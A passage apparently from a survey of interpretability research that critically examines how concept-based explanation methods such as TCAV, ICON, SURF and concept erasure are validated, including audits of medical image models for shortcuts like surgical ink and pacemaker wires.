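TCAV scores for six parts of the hand don't show that a seventh concept is missing. ICON's unexplained share is meant to show this. If the listed concepts and the class label explain only 40% of the variance at the logit, the other 60% must come from something else, which could be an unlisted concept or a listed concept that the layer represents in a way a weighted sum can't capture. ICON doesn't distinguish between these, and it can't identify the missing concept.

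A large share of unexplained variance is also normal. In the skin networks, it was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, as expected, since photos of skin differ in far more than nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. At the logits, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained with 40% rings. The second network had less unexplained variance because its shortcut, the rings, was on the list of concepts. So there is no threshold above which an analyst should suspect a shortcut. Comparing the share before and after adding a candidate concept is more informative.

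When a concept is missing from the list, its effect can also be attributed to a listed concept that correlates with it. For example, a network might use only the ring in the 200 images from the table, so that its activation is 1 with a ring and 0 without. An analyst who hasn't thought of rings lists only the diagnosis. The diagnosis has a correlation of 0.8 with the activation, so ICON attributes 64% of the variance to it and leaves 36% unexplained. This would suggest that the network mostly recognises melanoma, when it doesn't look at the lesion at all. Adding the ring to the list would change the result to 100% for the ring and 0% for the diagnosis. The more closely a shortcut follows the diagnosis in the probe dataset, the smaller the unexplained share, which makes the wrong result look more trustworthy.

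## Tests that remove, edit or rebuild concepts

In a network without a planted cue, researchers can still change a concept, in the photo or in the activation, and see how the output changes. They can also leave everything unchanged and check whether the explanation contains enough information to reconstruct the output. The two tests can give conflicting results for the same method. For example, CRAFT's importance scores did well in tests that removed its top concepts, but badly when other researchers tried to reconstruct the output from them.

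### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues express a concept's causal effect, described in the first section, as a formula. For a concept *C* and a classifier *f*, this causal concept effect is

CaCE(*C*) = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f*(*I*) is the output for an image *I*, and E is the average over images. The term do(*C* = 1) means making the concept present, whether or not it was there before, without changing anything else in the image. Without "do", the formula would compare images that show the concept with images that don't, and the difference would also include the effects of anything that tends to accompany the concept.

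They calculated both versions for networks that tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, each trained on data with a different link between colour and orientation.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal effect of colour | Difference without intervening | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
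| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network in the first row ignores colour. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would therefore show a difference of 0.20, nearly all of the 0.21. Comparing a concept's rule precision with the rate in images without the concept has the same weakness.

A TCAV score doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect, so it doesn't have to equal the causal effect. Still, a score of 0.76 is misleading for a concept with no effect, and effects of 0.39 and 0.47 both get a score of 0.96.

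The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. This fails for concepts that exclude each other, since turning a scene into night also removes "daylight". The effect also depends on how the change is made. Pasting a car onto a street photo may affect the output differently from photographing a street with a car in it.

### Letting a generator do the editing

Photos are harder to edit than coloured bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to generate images from a class label, a concept label and a code for everything else. In one method, they generated two images from the same code, with and without the concept, and compared the classifier's outputs. In the other, they encoded a real photo, switched its concept label, generated the altered version and compared it with the original.

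The results could be checked on scenes with a pasted object, where the true effect is known. The two classes, "bathroom" and "shower", had to be easily confused, because otherwise the classifiers learned to ignore the object. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained the object, its true effect was 0.694. Comparing pairs of generated images gave an estimate of 0.651, but comparing real photos with generated ones gave only 0.345. The second estimate may be lower because generated images differ from real photos in more than the concept.

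A generator can also learn the correlation it is supposed to break, for example by adding cars whenever someone requests a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Switching the class should have a large effect, and switching a label assigned at random should have almost none. On coloured digits, the effect of the random label was 0.003. Failing either check suggests that an estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong.

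For blond hair in celebrity photos, even the reference value came from another generator. The reference effect was 0.049 and the TCAV score was 0.755 in the data with the weakest link between hair colour and gender. Both values could be right, because a TCAV score counts even tiny effects.

### Sloths in restyled trees

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) used existing segmentation models to find the pixels that belong to a concept, such as trees. Instead of generating whole images, they changed only those pixels with style transfer, which gives an image region the look of another picture. They used 14 styles, including snow, graffiti and wood, and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell on the images that contained the concept.

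Altering trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on "three-toed sloth" by more than 30% but a VGG16's by less than 5%. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so an explanation of how one of them recognises sloths may not apply to the other. The effect also varies between classes, as altering grass lowered the VGG16's accuracy on "croquet ball" by 25% but didn't affect "collie". The sensitivity of "groom" to dresses and of "race car" to roads also makes sense.

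These figures don't measure the causal effect of having trees in the picture, because the trees are still there, covered in snow or graffiti. A fall in accuracy could mean that the network uses trees to recognise sloths, or that the strange texture interferes with its predictions. The choice of style also matters, since giving plants a floral look lowered accuracy on "damselfly" by 15% more than making them snowy. The comparison between the two networks is stronger evidence than either figure alone, because both were tested on the same kinds of edits. But ImageNet's test set has only about 50 photos per class, so the sloth figures probably come from a few dozen photos at most.

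A control edit helps to separate the effect of the concept from the effect of disturbing the image. Santurkar and colleagues used one when they reproduced a known weakness of CLIP, which tends to classify an object as an iPod if someone sticks a note saying "iPod" on it. They photographed six household objects, including a teapot and a mug, first unaltered, then with a blank piece of paper attached, and then with "iPod" written on the paper. CLIP recognised the objects with the blank paper but not those with the word, so the word, not the paper, must have caused the errors. A similar control for the sloths would apply the same styles to an equally large part of the photo that contains no trees.

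### Subtracting concepts from CLIP's score

Removing a concept from the network's numbers takes much less work than editing photos. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, using 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. CLIP turns an image and each class name into vectors and chooses the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Their method, EZPC, converts both vectors into values for 4,751 concepts, such as "a short beak". It multiplies the image's value for each concept by the class's value and adds the products to get the class's score.

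They then subtracted the largest products from the score and checked whether the prediction changed.

| Concepts removed | Average fall in the score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| 10 at random | close to 0 | 1.4% |

Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the products from EZPC's score and never altered CLIP's own vectors, so the test can't support their conclusion that CLIP itself uses these concepts to make its decisions. The score is a sum, so subtracting its largest terms has to lower it, and subtracting more of them lowers it further. EZPC chose the same class as CLIP for 92.9% of the images from these 100 classes and for 72.4% across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. As with bottleneck models, this agreement doesn't prove that the two work alike.

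The random removals show that subtracting ten arbitrary concepts does not change as many predictions. But this test is easy to pass, because ten random concepts out of 4,751 include only about one of the roughly 490 whose product exceeds 0.01 in an average image. A stricter test would erase the ten directions from CLIP's image vector, rerun CLIP's own comparison with the class names, and do the same with random directions that change the vector by an equal amount.

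The table also shows that 83.1% of predictions stayed the same after the ten concepts with the largest contributions were removed. EZPC shows the user these ten as its explanation, but they are usually not necessary for the prediction. The concepts overlap heavily, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 between their directions. For "black swan", the top concepts include "a swan", "a cygnet" and "a duck-like appearance", so removing some of them leaves many similar ones further down the list.

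### What goes missing along with the concept

Erasing a direction from a real activation may leave some of the concept behind or remove other concepts too, and the altered activation may be unlike any that the network normally computes. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject removal tests altogether because of these problems.

Avoiding one problem can cause the other. For example, suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and the concept directions are (1, 0) for stripes and (0.6, 0.8) for fur. A concept's strength is the dot product of its direction with the activation.

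| Activation | Strength of stripes | Strength of fur |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Stripes subtracted: (0, 4) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Stripes erased, fur preserved: (0, 6.25) | 0 | 5 |

Subtracting stripes also weakens fur, so a change in the prediction might be due to either. One can preserve fur by raising the second number to 6.25, but perhaps no photo ever produces a value above 5 there. If so, the rest of the network has never received such an activation, and we may learn little from its output about how it treats real photos. Kumar and Ahuja point to an attack that exploits this gap, in which researchers altered a model's behaviour only on unnatural inputs and so hid its reliance on undesirable features from the explanations.

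Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, compared three ways of erasing concepts:

- Orthogonal erasure works like the last row of the table. It makes the smallest change that sets the erased concepts to zero and preserves the strengths of all the others on a list.
- SpLiCE rewrites the activation as a sum of a few concepts, drops the erased ones and adds up the rest. Anything the sum doesn't capture is lost, even if nobody erases a concept. In a VGG19, this alone often changed the prediction.
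- LEACE uses labelled examples to find the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. If stripes and savannah go together in the examples, erasing stripes this way also removes part of the savannah.

The effect of erasing concepts depends heavily on the erasure method. Erasing 50 concepts from CLIP's image vectors with LEACE changed the prediction for 87.5% of images, but erasing the same concepts with either of the other two methods changed it for fewer than half.

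They also checked whether the erased concepts were gone. To erase a concept described in words, they translated a network's activation into CLIP's vector space, erased the concept there and translated the result back. They then applied a linear model to the network's activation, trained to output 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For horns in a ResNet18, the output was 0.77 at first, 0.65 after translating into CLIP's space and back without erasing anything, and 0.42 after erasing horns. In another test, the output for wheels fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when they erased wheels, but it also fell to 0.84 when they erased ears.

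Canizales and colleagues count these checks as passed because erasing a concept lowered its own reading more than it changed the others. But the reading of 0.42 for horns is still far from zero. Some of it may come from things that accompany horns, since linear probes pick those up too. With a different way of translating back, erasing wheels raised the reading for wheels from 0.93 to 10.6. Canizales and colleagues attribute this rise to erased vectors lying slightly outside the normal range, which is Kumar and Ahuja's second objection.

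These are good reasons not to rely on a single number from a removal test. Removal tests are still useful, though, because comparing removals that change the activation by similar amounts can show that one concept matters more than another.

### Sets that keep a prediction and sets that change it

Removing one concept at a time can't show how concepts work together. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of sets, using a fixed list of concepts:

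- A sufficient set keeps the prediction the same as long as its concepts stay, no matter which of the other concepts on the list someone erases. They call a minimal one an abductive explanation.
- A prediction-changing set changes the prediction when someone erases its concepts and leaves all the others. They call a minimal one a contrastive explanation.

A set is "minimal" if dropping any concept from it would make it no longer qualify. It need not be the smallest such set, so one image can have many minimal sets of different sizes.

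These sets differ between two cases that have the same Shapley values. If either "striped" or "black and white" is enough for the prediction "zebra", each concept is a sufficient set on its own, and the only prediction-changing set contains both. If the network needs both concepts, the only sufficient set contains both, and each concept is a prediction-changing set on its own.

Checking the definition of a sufficient set in full is impractical, because a list of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets. Canizales and colleagues instead erase all the other concepts at once and check whether the prediction stays the same. This is enough only if restoring a concept never switches the network away from its original prediction.

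That condition can fail. In the zebra photo from the section on combining scores, stripes contribute 3.0 to the zebra logit, grass 1.0, water −0.5 and the bias 0.2. Suppose the network predicts "zebra" whenever this logit is above 1.1. With grass alone, the logit is 1.2, so grass passes the shortcut test. But restoring water lowers the logit to 0.7 and changes the prediction, so grass isn't sufficient. Stripes are sufficient, because the logit stays at 2.7 or more whichever other concepts are present.

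To see how often this happens, Canizales and colleagues took sets that had passed the shortcut, restored up to ten other concepts one at a time and checked the prediction at each step. The prediction stayed the same in 71% to 99% of the checks for five groups of correctly classified images. For three groups of misclassified images, the figures were 99%, 65% and 53%, the last for satellite photos of rivers that a ResNet18 had classified as crops. The researchers consider the results good enough overall, but for those rivers, restoring concepts to a supposedly "sufficient" set changed the prediction in 47% of the checks.

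Prediction-changing sets provably don't have this problem, because they are minimal. If erasing only part of a set changed the prediction, that part would be a smaller prediction-changing set, and the original set would not be minimal. An analyst who has to choose should therefore trust these sets more.

An image often had hundreds of sets, and sometimes more than 10,000, but a few sets were common to many images. In the four groups that Canizales and colleagues examined most closely, five or fewer sets covered every image with at least one erasure method. "Harbour" was sufficient for some correctly classified photos of ships, and "forest" was sufficient for some photos of deer.

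Orthogonal erasure leaves in place everything the list doesn't cover, so calling the forest "sufficient" for deer doesn't mean that the network recognises deer by the forest alone. CLIP's vectors have 512 numbers and the lists had at most 300 concepts, and Canizales and colleagues had removed concepts that were too similar to the classes. Much of what makes a deer look like a deer may therefore have survived the erasure. The researchers also left out images whose prediction stayed the same when they erased the whole list.

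Some of the most common sets contained odd concepts, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite photos of crops. Canizales and colleagues see such sets as a way to detect that a network relies on irrelevant things. But the direction labeled "coal" could instead be responding to dark soil, in which case the error is in the label rather than the network.

### SURF: rebuilding the output from the explanation

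Kumar and Ahuja avoid removal entirely. They argue that if an explanation is faithful, a reader should be able to calculate the network's output from it, and the calculation should be simple, because otherwise the reader still doesn't understand how the concepts lead to the output. Their measure, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), estimates the logit of class *i* as

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ × *p*ᵢₖ

where *p*ᵢₖ is the value of concept *k* in the image, and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives this concept for class *i*. The sum is the surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the network. For the zebra photo, it adds the contributions of stripes, grass and water to get 3.5, which is the zebra logit without the bias.

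SURF then compares the surrogate with the network in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the network's logits and the surrogate's, over all images and classes. For the probability error, SURF converts both sets of logits into probabilities, halves the sum of their absolute differences for each image, and averages the results over the images. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.2, which means the surrogate has put a fifth of the probability on a different class from the network.

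To test SURF, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose faithfulness ranking they knew in advance. In the most faithful one, each class's concept was the direction of its weight vector in the network's final layer, and the concept's importance was the vector's length. This reproduces the logit exactly. The second kept these directions but used random importances, and the third used random directions and importances. Kumar and Ahuja compared SURF with two earlier measures, which rebuild the activation from the concept values and pass it to the network's final layer.

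| Explanation | Probability error (SURF) | Same class as the network (ICE's measure) | Same class as the network (ConceptSHAP's measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own weights | 0.000 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Everything random | 0.883 | 3.3% | 97.6% |

ICE's measure still gave a perfect result for random importances because it doesn't use the importances, so an explanation could rank water above stripes and get the same score. ConceptSHAP's measure gave random concepts a much higher score than the network's own weights. Its extra network can probably recover a lot of information from random directions, much as bottleneck models did when their concepts were random words.

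SURF passes this check, but the test favours it because SURF's formula has the same form as the network's final layer. The perfect explanation is also useless to a reader, since it amounts to "zebra, because the activation points in the zebra direction". Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF with a test of whether people can understand the concepts.

### Why CRAFT scores so badly

SURF was used to compare seven methods for discovering concepts on a ResNet-50 that sorts photos into about a hundred kinds of objects. Each method had five concepts per class. HU-MCD is the version of MCD that uses object outlines, and CDISCO finds directions with singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis.

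| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. In the table, however, CRAFT's surrogate predicts the same class as the network for 90.6% of the images, even though its probability error is almost as high as that of the random explanation.

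The likely reason is the scale of its importance scores. If the estimated logits are all small, the hundred or so classes get nearly equal probabilities, about 0.01 each, even if the right class has a slightly higher logit. When the network itself gives that class a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.89. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which were not designed to be weights in a sum. For the zebra photo, using them as weights gives 1.5 × 0.88 + 2.0 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 1.53 instead of 3.5.

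This may be harmless when a reader only wants to know which concepts matter most, because stripes still come first, but it matters when they want to know how much of the output the concepts account for. Multiplying all of CRAFT's scores by one well-chosen number might lower its error considerably. Reporting SURF before and after this rescaling would show how much of the error comes from scale alone.

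Judging the methods on every class also puts several of them at a disadvantage. CRAFT, ICE and MCD find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF uses the zebra concepts to estimate the zebra logit even for photos of buses, which those concepts were not meant to describe. Kumar and Ahuja identify this mismatch as one of the main causes of the errors. Sparse autoencoders share their concepts between classes, which probably explains part of their lead. Testing on every class is fair for explaining why the network chose "zebra" over "horse", but testing only on photos of zebras would be more appropriate for explaining what raises the zebra logit in those photos.

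Allowing more than five concepts per class didn't help most methods much. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO hardly improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors, and the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was better than MCD only when both had few concepts, although the paper that introduced it had reported an advantage based on removal tests.

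The ranking also depends on the task. In predicting attributes of celebrity faces, MCD's surrogate was right 96.6% of the time and the sparse autoencoder's 81.9%. In estimating a person's age, the sparse autoencoder's error averaged 3.67 years and CDISCO's 32.6 years. The other methods couldn't be used for this task.

SURF works only for the final layer, where a weighted sum is the correct form, so the benchmark doesn't cover concepts such as edges and textures that a network detects in its early layers.

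SURF never alters an image or an activation, so it avoids the problem of unnatural activations, but it can't separate concepts that always occur together. If every cow in the test photos stood on grass and no other animal did, a surrogate could estimate the "cow" logit from grass alone, even for a network that ignores grass. Erasing the grass from a few photos would expose the mistake.

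## Audits of medical image models

Concept scores are harder to test on medical images than on photos of zebras or cows. Nobody deliberately trains a working hospital model to rely on a known cue, and changing one property of a brain scan is harder than erasing the grass from a photo. Auditors have therefore used whatever checks they could, from asking a doctor to retraining the model.

### A sign from the wrong grade

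Kim and colleagues used TCAV to audit a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that threatens sight, from photos of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4, and doctors assign them based on particular signs. They used these signs as concepts and compared them using relative CAVs.

For grade 4 diabetic retinopathy, signs that doctors associate with that grade scored high and an unrelated one scored low. For grade 1, the expected sign (microaneurysms) scored high, but so did HMA, a category of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The model also often graded grade 1 eyes as grade 2, which seemed consistent with the high HMA score. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance for grade 1.

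The scores and the grading errors are facts about the model, but the claim that HMA causes the errors is an interpretation, because nobody changed HMA in an image or an activation to see what happened. The score doesn't clearly support that claim either. A high score for grade 1 means that a step toward HMA usually raises the grade 1 logit, which by itself favours the correct grade. HMA can cause over-grading only if it raises the grade 2 logit by more, which can't be determined from how often the grade 1 logit rises. If an engineer followed the doctor's advice literally and weakened only HMA's effect on the grade 1 logit, the model might assign grade 2 to more of these eyes.

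### Measuring cell nuclei

In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) asked whether a classifier that recognised breast tumour tissue with 92% accuracy relied on the properties of cell nuclei that pathologists use for grading. They computed six measures of size, shape and texture from 300 patches of breast tissue in which people had outlined the nuclei by hand, and fitted a regression concept vector for each measure. They dropped two shape measures because the regressions predicted them poorly, and scored the other four.

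| Score | Area | Contrast | Angular second moment (uniform texture) | Correlation (similar neighbouring pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| *Br* | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.53 | −1 |

Both scores indicate that contrast pushes the classifier toward "tumour" and that the last two measures push it away. The scores differ on area, which is probably the easiest of the four measures for a pathologist to interpret. A step toward larger nuclei raises the tumour probability in only about a third of the images, but by enough to make the average effect positive.

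Graziani and colleagues checked how well the regressions predicted the measures on new data. They improved the fit by summarising each feature map as one number, which raised *R*² for area in a late layer from 0.46 to 0.60. The fit confirms that the layer contains information about the nuclei, but doesn't show that the model's output depends on it. They also cited the explanations' agreement with clinical guidelines as support.

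The 300 patches also had no tumour labels, so nobody could look at tumour and healthy patches separately to check whether the vector for contrast partly represented tumours.

### Binge drinking or sex?

Rane and colleagues had labels for many more concepts when they used ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among concepts, on two models of brain scans. The scans came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each audit used 30 of these 31 concepts:

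| Group | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Demographics | age, sex, handedness |
| Socioeconomic status | deprivation index, employment status, household income |
| Physical health | body mass index (BMI), systolic blood pressure, cholesterol, neurological disease, physical activity |
| Cognitive tests | fluid intelligence, reaction time, trail making |
| Mental health | depression, anxiety, addiction, psychiatric disorder, self-harm, childhood trauma, life-threatening trauma, happiness, use of alcohol, cannabis and tobacco |
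| Scanner settings | scan date, site, table position, three position coordinates |

The first audit left out alcohol use and the second left out age, because these were too close to what the models predicted. In both, ICON also received the outcome as a label, to stand in for any biological features the model had learned.

The first model classified brain scans by whether the person reported binge drinking at least weekly or never. Earlier research had found signs of binge drinking in adolescents' brain scans, and the researchers wanted to know whether the scans of middle-aged and older people showed them too. The model was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which could indicate a weak sign of drinking in the brain.

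According to ICON, the model had mostly learned to recognise sex. The share of variance explained by sex grew toward the output, where it reached about 40%, more than any other concept. Once ICON had accounted for sex, binge drinking explained almost nothing more. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave importance to binge drinking, BMI and addiction too, so one couldn't tell from the probe alone whether the model had learned anything besides sex.

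To decide, the researchers trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so the advantage over guessing fell by about two thirds. This is indirect evidence about what the first network had learned, because it comes from a different model. It shows that a network learns little from these scans when sex doesn't help it predict binge drinking. Testing the first network on men and women separately would have been more direct.

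A rough calculation also supports ICON's result. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in the first sample, so with groups of about equal size, guessing from sex alone would be right (1 + 0.23) ÷ 2 = 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the model. A network with a different architecture reached 61.2% accuracy. In ICON's analysis, sex again explained the most variance at the output, about 46%.

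The retrained network still scored 53.3%, slightly better than guessing. With about 1,200 test participants, that is a little over two standard errors above 50%, so the scans may contain a faint sign of drinking. Neither ICON nor the retraining can be used to determine whether that sign reflects an effect of alcohol on the brain.

### What goes into a predicted brain age

The second model estimated people's ages from their brain scans. It was trained on scans from 10,000 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses, and its average error on 5,000 others was 2.89 years. Researchers hope to use the gap between predicted and real age to identify people whose brains have aged faster because of disease. The gap would be a poor marker of disease if it mostly reflected scanner settings or income.

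ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to age and under 1% to a few other concepts, and left about 22% unexplained. The 77% is weak evidence about how the network works. The output is a single number, so if age enters ICON's regression first, age's share is the squared correlation between predicted and real age, which mainly measures accuracy.

The 23 percentage points of variation in the predictions that age doesn't explain are essentially the brain-age gap. The listed concepts explained less than one of those points, so they account for very little of the gap, at least when combined in a weighted sum. The remainder could reflect disease, harmless differences between brains or noise.

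The linear probe gave very different results. Apart from age, it ranked employment status highest, followed by sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure. Retired people tend to be older, so a probe can partly predict employment status from the network's age estimate, even if the network responds only to age.

Rane and colleagues took the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, leaving out age. Two concepts were on both lists, which left eight to test in two ways:

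- **Matched groups.** For each concept, they drew two groups with the same distribution of ages. In one group the concept had its usual correlation with age, and in the other it had almost none. If the network used blood pressure as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the second group.
- **Conditional independence.** They predicted both the network's output and the concept from age and the other seven concepts, then checked whether the parts they couldn't predict were correlated. A correlation would mean that the output carries information about the concept beyond what age and the others provide.

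| Concept | ICON rank | Probe rank | Change in error (years) | Significant link beyond age and the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 1 | – | not testable | yes |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | yes |
| Alcohol use | 3 | – | −0.031 | yes |
| Table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | no |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | no |
| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | no |
| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | no |
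| Employment status | – | 1 | not testable | no |

None of the changes in error was significant, and the largest was only about 25 days. The second, more sensitive test found exactly the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest. Neither test supported the three concepts that only the probe had picked.

The result favours ICON, but slightly less clearly than it appears to in the table. Blood pressure only just missed significance (*P* = 0.0065, against a threshold of 0.00625). The first test also couldn't be used for either method's top concept. For employment, for example, the youngest age groups contained no retired people to balance against the others.

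Statistics can't determine which of the three small links would be a problem. A link with scan date is probably technical. But the brains of people who react more slowly or drink more might really have aged faster, which is what the gap is supposed to detect. A clinician would have to judge that using other evidence about the patients.

### Screening thousands of words

All these audits tested concepts that researchers had thought to list. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, instead tried the 20,000 most common English words, plus medical terms. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), explains large multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text. It works as follows:

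1. CLIP measures how similar each probe image is to each word. These similarities serve as concept labels, so nobody has to label images by hand.
2. The multimodal model receives each image with a question, such as whether the lesion is benign or malignant. VCR then fits a regression concept vector for each word, using CLIP's labels and the model's activations at the end of the prompt.
3. VCR computes how fast the log-probability of the answer "malignant" rises along this vector and averages the result over the images instead of counting signs.
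4. VCR repeats the procedure on resampled sets of images, keeps the words whose average differs significantly from zero and ranks them.

Janizek and colleagues first tested VCR on simple drawings. They trained models on images in which a feature went with the wrong answer, then used probe images in which the same feature went with the right answer. In 92% of cases, VCR correctly found that the feature lowered the probability of the right answer. A method that only correlated CLIP's labels with the model's output did so in 18%. VCR did not work for features such as left and right. For two of the eight pairs of features, the researchers chose the matching words only after seeing which ones scored high.

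On images of skin lesions, the accuracy of one model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, rose for patients with darker skin and fell for patients with lighter skin when the prompt included examples with answers. VCR suggested that what the model used also differed. The words "tattoo" or "Purpura/Petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant" in every setting except lighter skin with examples in the prompt. People had to interpret the direction that VCR found, because the images that best matched these words mostly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy.

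To test a prediction based on this, the researchers drew four purple dots on computer-generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" for darker skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but for lighter skin only when it didn't, as the VCR results had suggested.

The test confirms that purple dots affect the model, but not that it treats them as ink. The pictures contained no lesions, so a dot may have looked like one. Testing dots in other colours, or ink next to a real lesion, would help distinguish the two explanations. The test also doesn't show that ink caused the changes in accuracy, though there is separate evidence that ink can cause errors in a melanoma model. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a certified network in which surgical markings cut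 the share of harmless lesions it classified correctly from 84.1% to 45.8%.

In a larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, words such as "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the probability of "malignant". The images that best matched these words showed faces and scalps. The probability was also lower for generated skin on a face or scalp than for plain skin. The researchers describe this as a lower rating for "identical lesions", but these pictures had no lesions either, so nobody has tested whether the model underrates a cancer on the face. Dermatologists still need to decide whether the model should ignore a lesion's location.

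For chest X-rays, VCR ranked "wiring" among the top concepts for "abnormal", and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, because doctors use such devices on patients they already consider ill. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding wires to an X-ray or removing them.

### Why a medically sensible score is weak evidence

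The breast cancer study counted agreement with clinical guidelines as evidence for its scores, but an unfaithful score would often agree with the guidelines too. Medical signs are correlated with the diagnosis, so even a score that only measures correlation will tend to rank them highly. And if auditors take all their concepts from a clinical checklist, the top concept will be a recognised medical sign whatever the model does.

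Rahman and colleagues measured how often a sensible ranking of melanoma signs appears in classifiers that haven't learned what melanoma looks like. They trained 18 classifiers on skin images with shuffled melanoma labels. They then generated series of images in which one sign from a dermatologists' checklist became stronger, and recorded how much each classifier's melanoma logit rose. Of the four signs that the generator controlled best, pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 classifiers.

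Pigmentation also ranked first in 12 of 15 classifiers trained on the real labels, so this result is only about 1.3 times as likely for a real melanoma classifier as for one trained on shuffled labels (0.80 ÷ 0.61). The size of the effect is much more informative. Relative to the spread of each classifier's logits, it averaged 1.01 in six of the real classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled ones. The larger effect may not come from pigmentation alone, because the generator changed other signs along with it.

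A concept score can also give the expected answer because it shares a mistake with the model. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a blue-white veil over a lesion, using labels from another model. The images with high and low veil labels differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil. Strengthening the vessels raised the classifier's logit by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil, though the generator didn't control the veil well. TCAV still ranked the veil as the most important concept, probably because its example images were chosen using the same faulty labels.

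Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels to judge faithfulness, because an explanation should account for wrong predictions as well as right ones. A faithful explanation of a medical error may well look medically wrong. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical AI, likewise recommends testing whether an explanation fits medical knowledge separately from whether it fits the model. For example, it says that a clinically relevant explanation of a breast density estimate should focus on the dense tissue. An explanation could focus there even if the model relied on something else.

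A classifier's agreement with experts can also be genuine but incomplete. Rahman and colleagues describe an audit in which DeGrave and colleagues altered skin images with a generator and asked dermatologists what had changed. The five classifiers in the audit used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photo. An audit limited to a dermatologist's checklist would have missed the use of skin texture and colour balance.

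## Studies of people reading concept explanations

A correct score is of little use if people misinterpret it. When Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, they tested how well people interpret pixel heatmaps, the main alternative. They used two of their captioned-photo networks, one trained with correct captions and one with random captions, and asked 50 online workers whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of heatmap. In each task, the worker saw four photos with their heatmaps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were and reported their confidence.

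Workers got the right answer from the heatmaps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. But workers thought the caption was more important for the network trained with correct captions, and saw no difference between picture and caption for the other network.

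The workers never saw a TCAV score, so the experiment is evidence against heatmaps but doesn't show that people read TCAV scores any better. Showing the scores to a second group would have made the comparison fairer, though the task might have been too easy. Someone who sees 0.9 for the picture and 0.3 for the caption only has to compare two numbers, and would answer just as confidently if the scores were wrong.

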